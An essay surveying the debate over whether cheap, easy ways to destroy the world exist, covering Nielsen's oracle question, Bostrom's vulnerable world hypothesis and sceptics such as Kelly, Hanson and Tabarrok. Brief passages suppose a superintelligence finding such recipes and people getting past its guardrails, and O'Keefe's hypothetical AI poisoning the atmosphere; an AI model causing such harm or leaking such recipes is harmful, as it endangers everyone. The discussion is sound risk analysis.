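# Recipes for ruin: does a cheap and easy way to destroy the world exist?

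## What the question asks

A recipe for ruin is a simple, cheap and easily executed plan that could end humanity or do catastrophic damage to the whole world, and that governments could hardly hope to police. As far as anyone knows, nobody has found one. The physicist Michael Nielsen named the idea in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He imagined asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is an easy recipe by which a bright teenager, with $10,000 and a month's work, could build a device that destroys the entire world, without arousing any security concerns.

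Each condition removes a barrier that protects the world from existing weapons. Nuclear bombs have stayed in the hands of states because they are expensive, and a recipe that fits a small budget would not have that limit. The police would have little time to notice a plan that takes only a month, and a teenager has no expertise, so the recipe has to supply it. The question would be much less interesting if it allowed a superpower's budget and workforce, because the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War were already close to being able to destroy the world.

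Nielsen's wider subject was the danger from superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, but he told his readers to forget about AI for a while. Arguments about it tend to stall when one side says a future machine will have godlike powers and the other replies that no machine could. Asking about an oracle avoids that objection, because the oracle knows everything by stipulation. The question is then whether physics and human technology allow a recipe for ruin. It makes sense to ask whether anyone could find a recipe, by ordinary research or with a superintelligence, only if one exists. Nielsen expects the gap between present understanding and complete understanding to be extremely large, so an AI might speed up science enormously and still leave every such recipe undiscovered. Still, his intuition is that a near-future superintelligence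 could find them, and this worries him.

The answer also depends on what the oracle is assumed to know. The question first concerned what people could do with today's technologies. Two months later, in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, Nielsen (2023) imagined an oracle that also understood all possible future science. A yes is much more likely in that version, since the recipe might require a machine that won't be available for another century.

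### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the most careful earlier statement of the general worry. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy, and they cannot put a ball back.

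Loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

That condition roughly describes the world today. States' capacity for preventive policing is too limited to reliably stop a person or small group from committing a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.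 He uses "anarchic" in a mild sense, giving the example that well-run states forbid murder but some murders still happen. The world can withstand that failure rate as long as one murderer can do only limited harm.

The "unless" means that civilisation could survive even if the hypothesis is true. Bostrom thinks much stronger policing and global governance could stabilise a vulnerable world. A vulnerability can also end without these measures if someone invents an affordable defence or people lose the technology that created the danger.

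Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) sets a far higher threshold for a recipe for ruin, which must end humanity or kill, say, more than 90 per cent of people. With about 8 billion people alive, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths and 90 per cent is about 7.2 billion.

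Even the lower figure, a loss of 15 per cent of the population, has no modern precedent. By Bostrom's comparison, it is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the bar below extinction because he wanted to know when the expected harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic surveillance or world government, and a catastrophe well short of extinction might be enough.

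A plan can easily meet Bostrom's threshold and miss Nielsen's. A plan that killed three people in ten in total would reach twice Bostrom's minimum but only a third of Nielsen's. One that killed few people directly but held world output below half its former level for eleven years would also meet only Bostrom's threshold. So might a cheap bomb that destroys one city at a time, if hundreds of people used it independently. A good argument that nothing cheap could kill nearly everyone therefore provides almost no evidence about whether something cheap could kill 15 per cent.

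Nielsen treats the existence of a recipe for ruin as equivalent to Bostrom's hypothesis, but the two are not quite the same. Bostrom's claim is about capabilities that people will actually attain, so if a recipe existed and nobody ever found it, the oracle would answer yes and the hypothesis could still be false. Nielsen's own view allows for this, since *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) argues that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, however long people explore. The hypothesis could also be true without a cheap recipe, if the danger came from powerful states.

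*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) proposed an optimistic position, the friendly world hypothesis, which holds that even under today's governance, people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. Nielsen offers it as a very rough converse of the vulnerable world hypothesis, and the two are not exact opposites. Both would be true as worded if the worst that technology ever allowed were the near-certain death of a fifth of humanity, and neither would be right if the chance of ever reaching civilisation-ending capabilities were about even.

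Bostrom regards the world's vulnerability as an open question, but he thinks that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the world is not vulnerable. Ordinary testing cannot settle the question. Nielsen notes that inventing a cheap technology that wipes everyone out would, in a sense, refute the friendly world hypothesis. A written proof would also be dangerous, because the most convincing argument that a recipe exists would be the recipe itself. Both sides therefore have to reason from precedent, physics and how discoveries usually happen.

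### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways a technology could devastate civilisation by who does the damage and why.

- Type-0: the technology carries a hidden risk, and people who use it in good faith cause the disaster by accident. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into another form, an outcome to which published analyses give a negligible chance.
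- Type-1: the technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. Here he imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials.
- Type-2a: powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do it, as they might if whichever state launched its nuclear weapons first would escape retaliation.
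- Type-2b: a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up to devastation. Global warming would be a case if the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is.

A recipe for ruin belongs under Type-1, where the danger comes from destruction being cheap and easy. A Type-2a weapon could cost a trillion dollars and be just as threatening, because the threat comes from the incentives of the few governments that own it. Types 2a and 2b also involve people with ordinary motives, whereas Type-1 depends on unusual ones. Hardly anyone would choose to destroy a city if they would suffer greatly for it, but Bostrom argues that when enough people have the means, a few of them will also want to.

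The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to count as a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to make one bulky nuclear bomb with a fairly low yield. That might not amount to a civilisational vulnerability, because the great majority of cities could well escape. He then keeps the team and the year's work but replaces the bomb with a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. He expects that civilisation would then probably be gone within a few years. Nielsen's teenager is an extreme case, needing very little effort to cause total destruction. Many plans that need more effort or do less damage would still be Type-1 vulnerabilities.

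The earliest versions of the worry were about governments. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) wrote in *The Atomic Bomb* that humanity would have to acquire "some slight degree of common sense" or perish. That November he asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could survive or must destroy itself, and predicted that atomic bombs would quickly become both more destructive and much cheaper (Hansard, 1945). He proposed abolishing war, which addresses the danger from states. The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, traced the crisis to technology that had outgrown a finite and politically divided planet. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, shifted the focus to individuals. He warned of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", for which a small group would need neither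 large facilities nor rare raw materials.

### Four hopes in a chain

If recipes for ruin are a real possibility, safety rests on four hopes, and Nielsen has strong doubts about all of them. The first is that no such recipe exists. The second is that if one does exist, a superintelligence will not be able to find it. The third is that if an AI does find it, the AI's guardrails, the training and controls that make it refuse dangerous requests, will keep the recipe from human users. The fourth is that nobody who gets past the guardrails will have both the will and the ability to use what they learn.

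Little in this list depends on AI. A human researcher could make the discovery, and secrecy would then do the work of the guardrails. In either case disaster requires all four hopes to fail, so its probability is a product:

P(disaster) = P(exists) × P(found, if it exists) × P(gets out, if found) × P(used, if it gets out)

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance that a recipe exists is 50 per cent, that someone then finds it within a given period 40 per cent, that it then gets out 50 per cent, and that someone willing and able then uses it 60 per cent. The chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6 per cent. Disaster is fairly unlikely even though none of the four figures is extreme. If any one of the hopes were certain to hold, the chance would be zero.

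The "if" in each term means that every figure after the first assumes the earlier hopes have already failed, and those failures are probably correlated. A very simple recipe is easier to find than a complicated one, takes fewer words to pass on, and can be followed by more people. Anyone who estimated the last three figures from dangerous technologies in general, most of which are difficult, would set them too low. If they are raised to 70, 80 and 90 per cent, the same even chance that a recipe exists gives a 25 per cent chance of disaster. The figures also depend on the period considered, since a secret kept for ten years may not be kept for two hundred.

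### A matter of degree

Nielsen thinks the first term in the product depends partly on the world in which someone carries out a plan. He says he once thought of it as a fixed fact of nature, at least for a given level of technology, but now finds that too simple. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems of the people exposed to it. Fire is far less dangerous in a city with fire-retardant materials, firefighters and building laws than in one without them. The same instructions could therefore be a recipe for ruin in one century and cause only a local emergency in another.

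For this reason, the most useful form of the oracle question may be a variant Nielsen gives: what is the least it would cost the teenager to do it? The answer is a price, which can change over time. Nielsen now argues that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time than whether the hypothesis is true or false. In 1900, on his account, the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, although maintaining the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He believes that by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. This last judgement is the most open to dispute of the three, since no small group has ever caused such destruction.

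## The case that such plans exist

Of the two main writers on the subject, Bostrom and Nielsen, Nielsen now makes the stronger claim. Bostrom only warns against confidence that the world is safe, and proving the vulnerable world hypothesis was not a main aim of his paper. Someone who put the chance of a black ball at 20 per cent could agree with him. Nielsen took the friendly world for granted for most of his life, and in November 2023 he wrote only that people may discover recipes for ruin. A year later, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024), he called it likely that they eventually will if discovery continues under present institutions. By February 2026 he thought it very likely that a superintelligence would find such recipes.

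He has not published a full argument for this. In 2024 he wrote that a detailed one would have to convey an entire culture, meaning the habits of thought that scientists pick up over thousands of hours of training. His essays do contain several shorter arguments, which fit together roughly like this:

1. Matter has repeatedly turned out to have powers that nobody suspected until they understood the theory.
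2. People will keep deepening their understanding because of the benefits, and the same understanding makes destruction easier.
3. People who understand a system can search it deliberately and reach arrangements that would never arise by chance.
4. People have explored only a tiny part of what is possible, and they have done it slowly.

The conclusion is that a cheap and simple way to destroy the world may well lie in the unexplored part, with ignorance as the main barrier. But none of the four premises is about cost, so even if all of them are true, they give no reason to expect the undiscovered danger to be cheap.

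### Surprises in matter

Someone who had never seen fire would hardly believe a description of it. Nielsen imagines telling such a person about something that chars whatever it touches, moves quickly, sustains itself and can destroy an area the size of a country. Superconductivity, in which some materials carry electric current with no resistance, would have sounded just as miraculous before its discovery.

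Nielsen's most detailed example is the atomic bomb. To anyone who has never heard of nuclear weapons, it sounds absurd that two people could carry enough inert metal to destroy a city. He thinks it becomes plausible only to someone who understands relativity, particle physics and branching processes, in which each event sets off more than one further event. Branching allows a small start to have a huge effect. If every event causes two more, a single event becomes about 10²⁴ after eighty rounds.

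Experience with older technology did not help people foresee this. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, told President Truman that the bomb would never go off, and added that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". He knew the navy's weapons well and had been a physics and chemistry teacher at the US Naval Academy, but his expertise was in chemical explosives, and the bomb worked on a different principle.

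Experts can also miss things in their own field. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in the Pacific, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. According to Nielsen, they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. This is weaker evidence than the discovery of fission, because the designers already knew that the device would be enormously destructive and only underestimated a power they had found years earlier.

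Many people reject the idea of recipes for ruin because they feel that large effects need large causes. Nielsen agrees that this holds in many areas of life, but gives fire as a counterexample. One person can start a fire at no cost and cause many deaths and billions of dollars in damage. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. He adds that fire might come close to being a recipe for ruin if the atmosphere had much more oxygen. It seems to be mostly chance that fire isn't one, or else a selection effect, since people would probably not exist on a planet where enormous firestorms were common.

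These examples are good evidence that matter has powers nobody has found yet, but much weaker evidence that one of those powers is a recipe for ruin. The list is selective, because nobody has counted the surprising discoveries that turned out to be harmless. Superconductivity, for example, was as strange as fission but gave nobody a way to kill large numbers of people. The dangerous discoveries are not recipes for ruin either, since fires burn out or people put them out, and nuclear bombs need fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), which few states can make. A sceptic can accept this history and still ask why the next surprise should be both cheap and worldwide in its effects.

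### Benefits and dangers together

Nielsen argues that even a cautious civilisation cannot make only the useful discoveries, because deep understanding is always dual use. A fundamental theory applies to matter in general, so it gives people more control over all kinds of matter, which they can use to heal or to kill. They will keep developing the theory because they want the healing.

Nielsen returns to the example of quantum mechanics in almost every essay. It led to much of modern molecular biology, materials science and computing, but also underpinned nuclear weapons. Nielsen says people could not have had those benefits without the bomb. He writes that some may think physicists should have avoided quantum mechanics for that reason, but by no means everyone would agree. Von Neumann made the same general point in 1955, writing that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that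 nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs".

Nielsen compares understanding in biology to a dial. Someone who learns to turn it one way to improve a treatment can often turn it the other way to do harm. He concedes that the comparison is only a rule of thumb and doesn't fit nuclear weapons, which depend on an abrupt change, when a chain reaction begins to grow. He also concedes that we can't settle by logic whether deeper understanding brings more good than bad. The answer depends on how our universe is built, and so far good and bad have been thoroughly mixed.

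The dual-use argument explains why people are unlikely to stop looking, which the history of surprises does not. But quantum mechanics is a poor example of knowledge that makes destruction cheap, because the nuclear weapons that came out of it are so hard to make that only a few governments have ever had them. Dual use is a reason to expect more dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't show how many people will be able to act on it.

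### Searching on purpose

A dangerous arrangement of matter could be possible and yet never have occurred in Earth's history. Nielsen points out that the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of parts, so random motion goes through them extremely slowly. For example, 100 positions with ten options each give 10¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements. If 10⁴⁰ new ones had formed every second for Earth's 4.5 billion years, only about one in 10⁴³ would have formed by now.

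Suppose that a chemist understands what each position does and can test the positions one at a time. With ten options at each of 100 positions, this takes at most 1,000 tests. Real problems can rarely be split up this way, because the best choice at one position usually depends on the others, but understanding still shortens the search enormously. Nielsen argues more generally that people usually find dangerous new weapons because they understand better where to look, not by chance. The fact that no such catastrophe has happened by accident is therefore only limited reassurance.

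People also began searching on purpose only recently. In his 2026 talk, Nielsen asks sceptics to remember that "a very slow-moving species" found all the threats known today, and that a superintelligence might find new ones ten or a hundred times faster. Similarly, in Bostrom's urn, a run of safe draws may be weak evidence about what remains. If, to take an invented figure, one major invention in 1,000 were a black ball, there would be about a 61 per cent chance of making 500 inventions without drawing one, and about an 86 per cent chance of drawing at least one in the next 2,000.

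In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that this picture treats invention as a lottery. Bostrom attributes humanity's survival to luck, but luck is very hard to prove, and the urn is at best a crude model. Engineers build each technology on neighbouring ones through many steps of testing and improvement. Ćirković therefore thinks that people could map the space of possible technologies, identify the black balls and avoid drawing them. Such a map would also let them judge whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

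His objection works best for inventions that are close to existing knowledge. In 1890, before the discovery of radioactivity, nobody could have put the atomic bomb on a map of possible technologies. Ćirković raises the worry that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only a weak connection to what people already know. He replies that experts have often wrongly called tasks impossible. Even so, such a map would be least reliable where Nielsen expects the worst surprises.

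The more untried plans there are, the more likely it is that one of them is a recipe for ruin, but the less likely anyone is to find it. There are far fewer simple plans, and people tend to try them early. The world's survival so far is therefore stronger evidence against a recipe that uses ordinary tools and a few steps than against a complicated one. That evidence becomes much weaker once a new instrument or theory makes new simple plans possible.

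### A planet without fire

Nielsen has sketched a world in which all four premises hold and the conclusion is true. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and much of its surface is sand made of magnesium metal instead of silica. A thin layer of magnesium oxide, formed when the air still held a little oxygen, protects the metal in each grain. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire.

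One of them then makes a small amount of oxygen and a very intense spark. The spark ignites a few grains through their coating. Magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide, in a reaction that chemists write as

2Mg + CO₂ → 2MgO + C

The atmosphere, which previously prevented fires, now feeds this one. The heat ignites neighbouring grains of sand, and if the sand is widespread enough, the fire burns everything in its path.

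Before the inhabitants understood chemistry, they would have had good reason to feel safe. Their long history would have included no fires, they would have known of no way one could start, and their atmosphere would have put out sparks. Once they understood chemistry, anyone could have started the fire with very little effort. A world can therefore look safe to intelligent, careful observers and still contain a recipe for ruin. People on Earth can't conclude they are safe merely because they have never seen a recipe and can't imagine one.

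The example doesn't show that the Earth is such a world, or that such worlds are common. Nielsen chose the atmosphere and the sand to produce the result. He says he has made only a few basic checks on how magnesium oxidises and how it burns in carbon dioxide, and hasn't done the detailed calculation. He suggests that someone do the calculation and then the experiments, which would pose no large-scale danger on Earth. The example also needs an explanation of how a planet came to have deserts of pure magnesium, which is so reactive that on Earth it occurs almost entirely in compounds. The sand must also have survived every lightning strike and meteorite until the inhabitants learned chemistry. If these details failed, another imaginary planet might serve instead, but until someone works one out fully, the example is a plausible sketch.

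### "Then show us one"

The obvious challenge to anyone who believes in recipes for ruin is to produce one. Nielsen reports an AI investor's complaint that the "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. He sympathises with the complaint but thinks people should be glad of the vagueness. He gives three reasons, which he calls persuasion paradoxes, why strong arguments about existential risk are hard to make.

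- **A convincing example would itself be the danger.** Even a partial argument carries some of the risk, since each step it fills in brings a working recipe closer. Nielsen compares this to a boss who asks an employee to make the case for firing them, which is a good moment to be incompetent.
- **A strong enough warning tends to prevent what it predicts.** If someone in the early 1940s had publicly shown that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them.
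- **Any danger that people can describe in detail doesn't need superhuman intelligence to discover.** Novelists have the same trouble with characters who are much cleverer than they are.

Nielsen wrote these points about superintelligence, and they don't all apply equally to recipes for ruin. The problem of describing what a superhuman mind would find matters only if the recipe is beyond human researchers. A convincing example is dangerous no matter who finds it, so Nielsen cut a section on specific pandemic agents when he published his 2026 talk, although all the material was already public. He expected critics to call a talk vague if it left out details and irresponsible if it included them. He also admits that the puzzle attracts him, as he suspects it does many scientists, and says that they should resist trying to prove that a recipe exists.

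How much this excuses depends on how likely an example would have been to surface. Suppose that someone begins with an even chance that a recipe exists, and thinks that if one did exist there would be a 90 per cent chance of seeing no public example by now, because nobody had found it or because those who had kept quiet. If no recipe exists, the chance of seeing no example is 100 per cent. The updated probability that one exists is then

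0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

or 47 per cent, hardly a change. A sceptic who thinks that there would be only a 50 per cent chance of silence gets 33 per cent. So Nielsen can reasonably say that missing examples prove little. But on no assumption does the silence push the probability above where it started. Anyone who claims to have a secret too terrible to share can offer the same excuse, and it gives nobody a reason to believe them.

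Caution can't be the main reason for the silence, because Nielsen says that nobody knows of a recipe yet. It can only explain why people who have found fragments of one might keep them private. Those people could still show a detailed argument to a government or a small group of trusted experts without publishing it. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Nielsen points out that they brought him detailed claims, rather than an intuition, about which materials would undergo fission, how the reaction would run away and what the government should do. Nielsen agrees that it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument.

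Private review can't help with a recipe that depends on science nobody has yet. The claim that such a recipe exists is very hard to refute, because it covers all possible future technologies and people will explore only a small share of them. Evidence can still make it more or less plausible. If a superintelligence searched chemistry, physics and biology for decades without finding a recipe, the case would be much weaker. Nielsen expects the arrival of superintelligence to settle his disagreement with an acquaintance he respects, who thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis is extremely unlikely. He expects that one of them will be shocked to learn why he was mistaken, and he hopes that he is the one who is wrong.

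### Who finds it plausible

Neither could prove his view to the other, and Nielsen attributes the disagreement to their different training. He has noticed the same pattern in many conversations. Quite a few scientists he considers imaginative, with a broad, long-term view of technology, find recipes for ruin plausible. He suspects that many economists are unconvinced because they have little feeling for how much hidden potential matter has. He adds that physicists and chemists often have poor intuitions about economics and scarcity.

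Nielsen had expected people to divide into those who instinctively say yes and those who instinctively say no, but he found a third group who don't want to engage with the question. He thinks they choose the friendly world by default, without having to argue for it. One of his examples is the programmer John Carmack, who declined to consider the question. Nielsen doubts that self-interest explains this, because he thinks Carmack is too thoughtful and honest, and he again suspects a difference in training. Refusing to answer isn't evidence either way, but it leaves in place existing policy, which is based on the assumption that the world is friendly.

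Intuition can be good evidence when people have made many similar judgements and soon found out whether they were right. Physicists and chemists have had that practice with unexpected behaviour in matter, so their sense that more remains to be discovered deserves some weight. Nobody has had it with recipes for ruin, because there has never been a case to learn from. Even physicists' intuition is unreliable where current theory doesn't apply. When Nielsen asked on Twitter what would happen if an electron with an energy far beyond the reach of present theory hit the Earth, the few people with relevant expertise disagreed. An economist's doubts are also informative about whether a teenager could get the materials and how quickly institutions would respond.

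There are also reasons to discount the believers. Nielsen bases his account of who believes what on his own conversations, not a survey. He warns that many of the firmest believers in danger from superintelligence have no expertise in any relevant science and take their intuitions from science fiction, which only has to be plausible as a story. In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) also suggests that distrust of the universe often comes less from scientific belief than from instinct and emotional disposition, shaped by experiences such as personal tragedy.

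Nielsen compares this disagreement to the early dispute about global warming. Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus came decades later, after much more observation. Nobody yet has even a rough model of what share of possible technologies would allow cheap mass destruction. Until someone does, the fact that belief follows training and temperament is a reason for both sides to be less sure. That supports Bostrom's warning against confidence more than Nielsen's "very likely".

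## The case that the world is safer than that

People who doubt that recipes for ruin exist can point to evidence as well as intuition. If technology were steadily putting mass destruction within reach of smaller groups, the harm that small groups do should have grown, and the increase should be visible in data. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) listed the means that worried people in the technology world: guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes. He had "yet to see anyone show a data series" with a rising trend for any of them.

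### Deaths per attacker

The writer Kevin Kelly goes further and denies that there is a trend. In *Myth of the Lone Villain* (2012), which he has since updated for AI, Kelly proposes that a person working alone today can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He asked weapons experts how many people one attacker could kill, and they answered several hundred, both for old methods, such as fire or sinking a ship, and for new ones, such as drones and machine guns. He found nobody on Wikipedia's long list of rampage killers who had killed more than 100 people. In 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner crashed it in the Alps and killed the 149 other people aboard, which is within Kelly's upper limit.

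Kelly suspects that the same holds for teams. The 19 hijackers of September 11 killed about 3,000 people, or roughly 160 each, and the figure is lower if it includes planners and supporters. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and by his figures its two bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or roughly one to three deaths per worker.

Kelly's first reason is that killing many people at once is complicated, so it takes many helpers, and each added helper is another person who might refuse or report the plan. His second is that a lone inventor has trouble testing a weapon of mass destruction without dying from it. He accepts that people could invent something that let one person kill many thousands, but he expects social pressure to stop the work.

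This is a good explanation of why existing weapons haven't produced a lone mass killer on a larger scale. But a recipe for ruin is by definition a plan that needs few helpers, so the explanation doesn't rule one out. Kelly's ratio for the atomic bomb also counts all the effort of discovery against the first two bombs used. Governments later built thousands more without having to discover fission again, and someone following a recipe wouldn't have to repeat the discovery behind it either.

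Kelly has no data series either. He compares experts' estimates with a list of killers, and has no comparable count for the ancient world. In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues instead that a small group can now cause more destruction than ever before. He adds that the psychologist Steven Pinker's figures on falling violence, which Kelly cites, are averages. An average can improve while the worst case gets worse. If ordinary murders fell from 10,000 a year to 5,000 while the deadliest single attack rose from 10 deaths to 1,000, total deaths would still fall by about 4,000.

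### Lethality per dollar

Hanson also quotes a result from Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk. Sandberg plotted military historian Trevor Dupuy's score for weapons, the Theoretical Lethality Index, and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. When he divided the scores by cost, however, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equal. Heavier weapons also need large support teams, and he found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

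Dupuy's group, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, set out the index in *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a report for the US Army. The index multiplies several properties of a weapon, including its rate of fire, the number of potential targets per strike, its range and its accuracy. *On Lethality* (Hinck, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as the number of people the weapon could kill in one hour. *The Deadliest Weapon of All Time* (24/7 Wall St., 2022) gives a sword a score of 20 and a 25-megaton hydrogen bomb a score of 210 billion. The bomb's score is about 26 times the number of people alive, so it makes sense only as a theoretical capacity against unlimited targets.

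If lethality per dollar stayed constant, this would be reassuring, because a catastrophe would always cost far more than an ordinary attack. Katja Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, found some support for this. Nuclear weapons greatly increased explosive power per pound, but at first they hardly increased explosive power per dollar. An early 200-kiloton weapon cost about $25 million to make after development, or $125 for the equivalent of a tonne of TNT. Nielsen's teenager, with $10,000, could pay for only 1/2,500 of such a bomb, which would be useless.

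The comparison is fragile, though. The Dupuy Institute's *Cost and Lethality* (2019), which reprints a 2001 post by its president, Christopher Lawrence, warns that such scores were built for a combat model and aren't meant for use outside it. Lawrence had never seen an analysis that compared lethality with cost, and thought a proper one would have to include training, supply, intelligence and much else. The result also depends on which weapons are compared. On the scores above, a hydrogen bomb would have to cost about $1 trillion for its lethality per dollar to be as low as a $100 sword's. A reader also pointed out under Hanson's post that thieves don't pay for the weapons they steal.

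The index also leaves out self-propagating processes, such as fires and epidemics, which believers in recipes for ruin worry about most. It scores weapons by what they do to their targets. The damage from a self-propagating process depends little on how much the person who started it spent, so a constant price per death among rifles and bombs is no evidence about the price of starting one.

### Attack against defence

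Even if attackers get more powerful, defenders may too. The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to do harm with a set of technologies compared with how hard it is to prevent that harm. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that this balance rarely changes, even through technological revolutions, and that anyone who expects the next technology to upset it therefore needs strong evidence.

His first evidence is from computing. Since the 1970s the cost of computation has fallen about ten-million-fold, and criminals now carry more computing power than the largest companies once owned. Cyberattacks continue, but hackers have not overrun everything, as someone told this in 1970 might have expected, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage. American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in line with growth in the economy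 and in the share of it that is online. The cost of sequencing a human genome has also fallen about a million-fold, with no noticeable change in how often biological attacks occur or how much damage they do.

Tabarrok's other main piece of evidence is a graph of deaths in war per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies enormously from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. He tentatively suggests that this is because every attacker is also a defender, since invaders must hold what they conquer and hackers must protect their own machines. A technology that makes attack easier therefore helps and hurts both sides.

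The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization found another mechanism that would keep deaths down. Armies generally responded to deadlier weapons by spreading out, so that fewer soldiers were exposed to each one. This supports Tabarrok's view that people adapt. But spreading out works only when a weapon's effects are limited to an area, so it would not protect people from a danger that reaches the whole planet.

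Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replies that deaths in war don't measure the balance between attack and defence, which scholars usually define for a pair of states and a particular territory. In theory, easier attack leads to more wars, but easier defence can make wars longer and deadlier, as it did in the First World War. The death rate could therefore stay level even if the balance changed a lot. O'Keefe suggests that changes in territory would be a better measure. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, whereas he is 99 per cent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago held less than 1 per cent.

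He also argues that the long-run trend is the wrong measure, because a temporary advantage can be enough. Many societies in history were conquered or wiped out, and it didn't help them that their conquerors later had to defend themselves. Some attackers also never have to become defenders. O'Keefe's example is an AI that poisons the atmosphere, which it doesn't need to breathe. The same is true of people who want to die along with everyone else, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. Tabarrok's mechanism works for states with something to lose, but not for these people, who matter most to a recipe for ruin.

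The same graph shows a trend that Tabarrok doesn't emphasise. By O'Keefe's reading, conflicts that killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide never happened before 1600, then happened several times a century. A reader objected that this may have little to do with weapons. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the population, on one estimate, but hardly affected the world total. By 1914 much of the world was fighting at once, so a lower death rate within each country could still produce a higher one overall. O'Keefe agreed that this was a good point. He also concedes that past conflicts have killed barely more than 1 per cent of humanity, so the graph gives no reason to expect a war that kills nearly everyone.

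### More than one balance

A later essay from The Course Correct argues that there is no single offence-defence balance. It defines a balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, and uses three imaginary countries to show that the ratio depends on who is attacking whom, and for what. The ratio might be 3:1 for seizing half of a mountainous neighbour, 1:1 for seizing all of it if the neighbour has too few people to guard the whole territory, and 1:2 for attacking a country with an exposed coast.

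When either side might strike first, the essay multiplies the two balances. If the first country faces 3:1 when it attacks and 1:6 when it defends, the product is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, which favours attack for both sides. If the first country then builds walls that raise the 1:6 to 1:1, the product becomes 3, and both sides do better to defend.

But the third country has secretly stockpiled a highly transmissible biological weapon and held back only because it feared that the disease would spread to its own people, a fear the walls remove. If the balance between these two countries is now 1:50, the geometric mean of that and 3:1 is √(0.02 × 3) ≈ 0.24, or about 1:4. By that measure, the walls have made the system as a whole favour attack.

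The figures are invented, and the essay says it is an open question how to combine balances. But its main point still limits what Tabarrok's evidence can prove. An average over centuries of war and crime could stay flat while the balance between a single attacker and everyone else changed drastically. His figures on cybersecurity also end in 2020, before AI systems were finding software flaws in large numbers. He does establish that enormous changes in technology have often not led to the disasters someone might have predicted from the technology alone.

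### Knowledge as protection

The physicist David Deutsch gives the optimists' most general argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch holds that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they have the right knowledge, and that all evils are therefore due to a lack of it. Problems will keep arising, but they can be solved. On this view, slowing progress is dangerous, because nobody can foresee every threat, and a society with more knowledge and wealth will be better able to deal with whatever comes. The study of disease, for example, has given people vaccines and antibiotics. Kelly argues similarly that if an AI could replace the hundreds of helpers a villain now needs, society could use equally capable AIs to identify and stop the villain.

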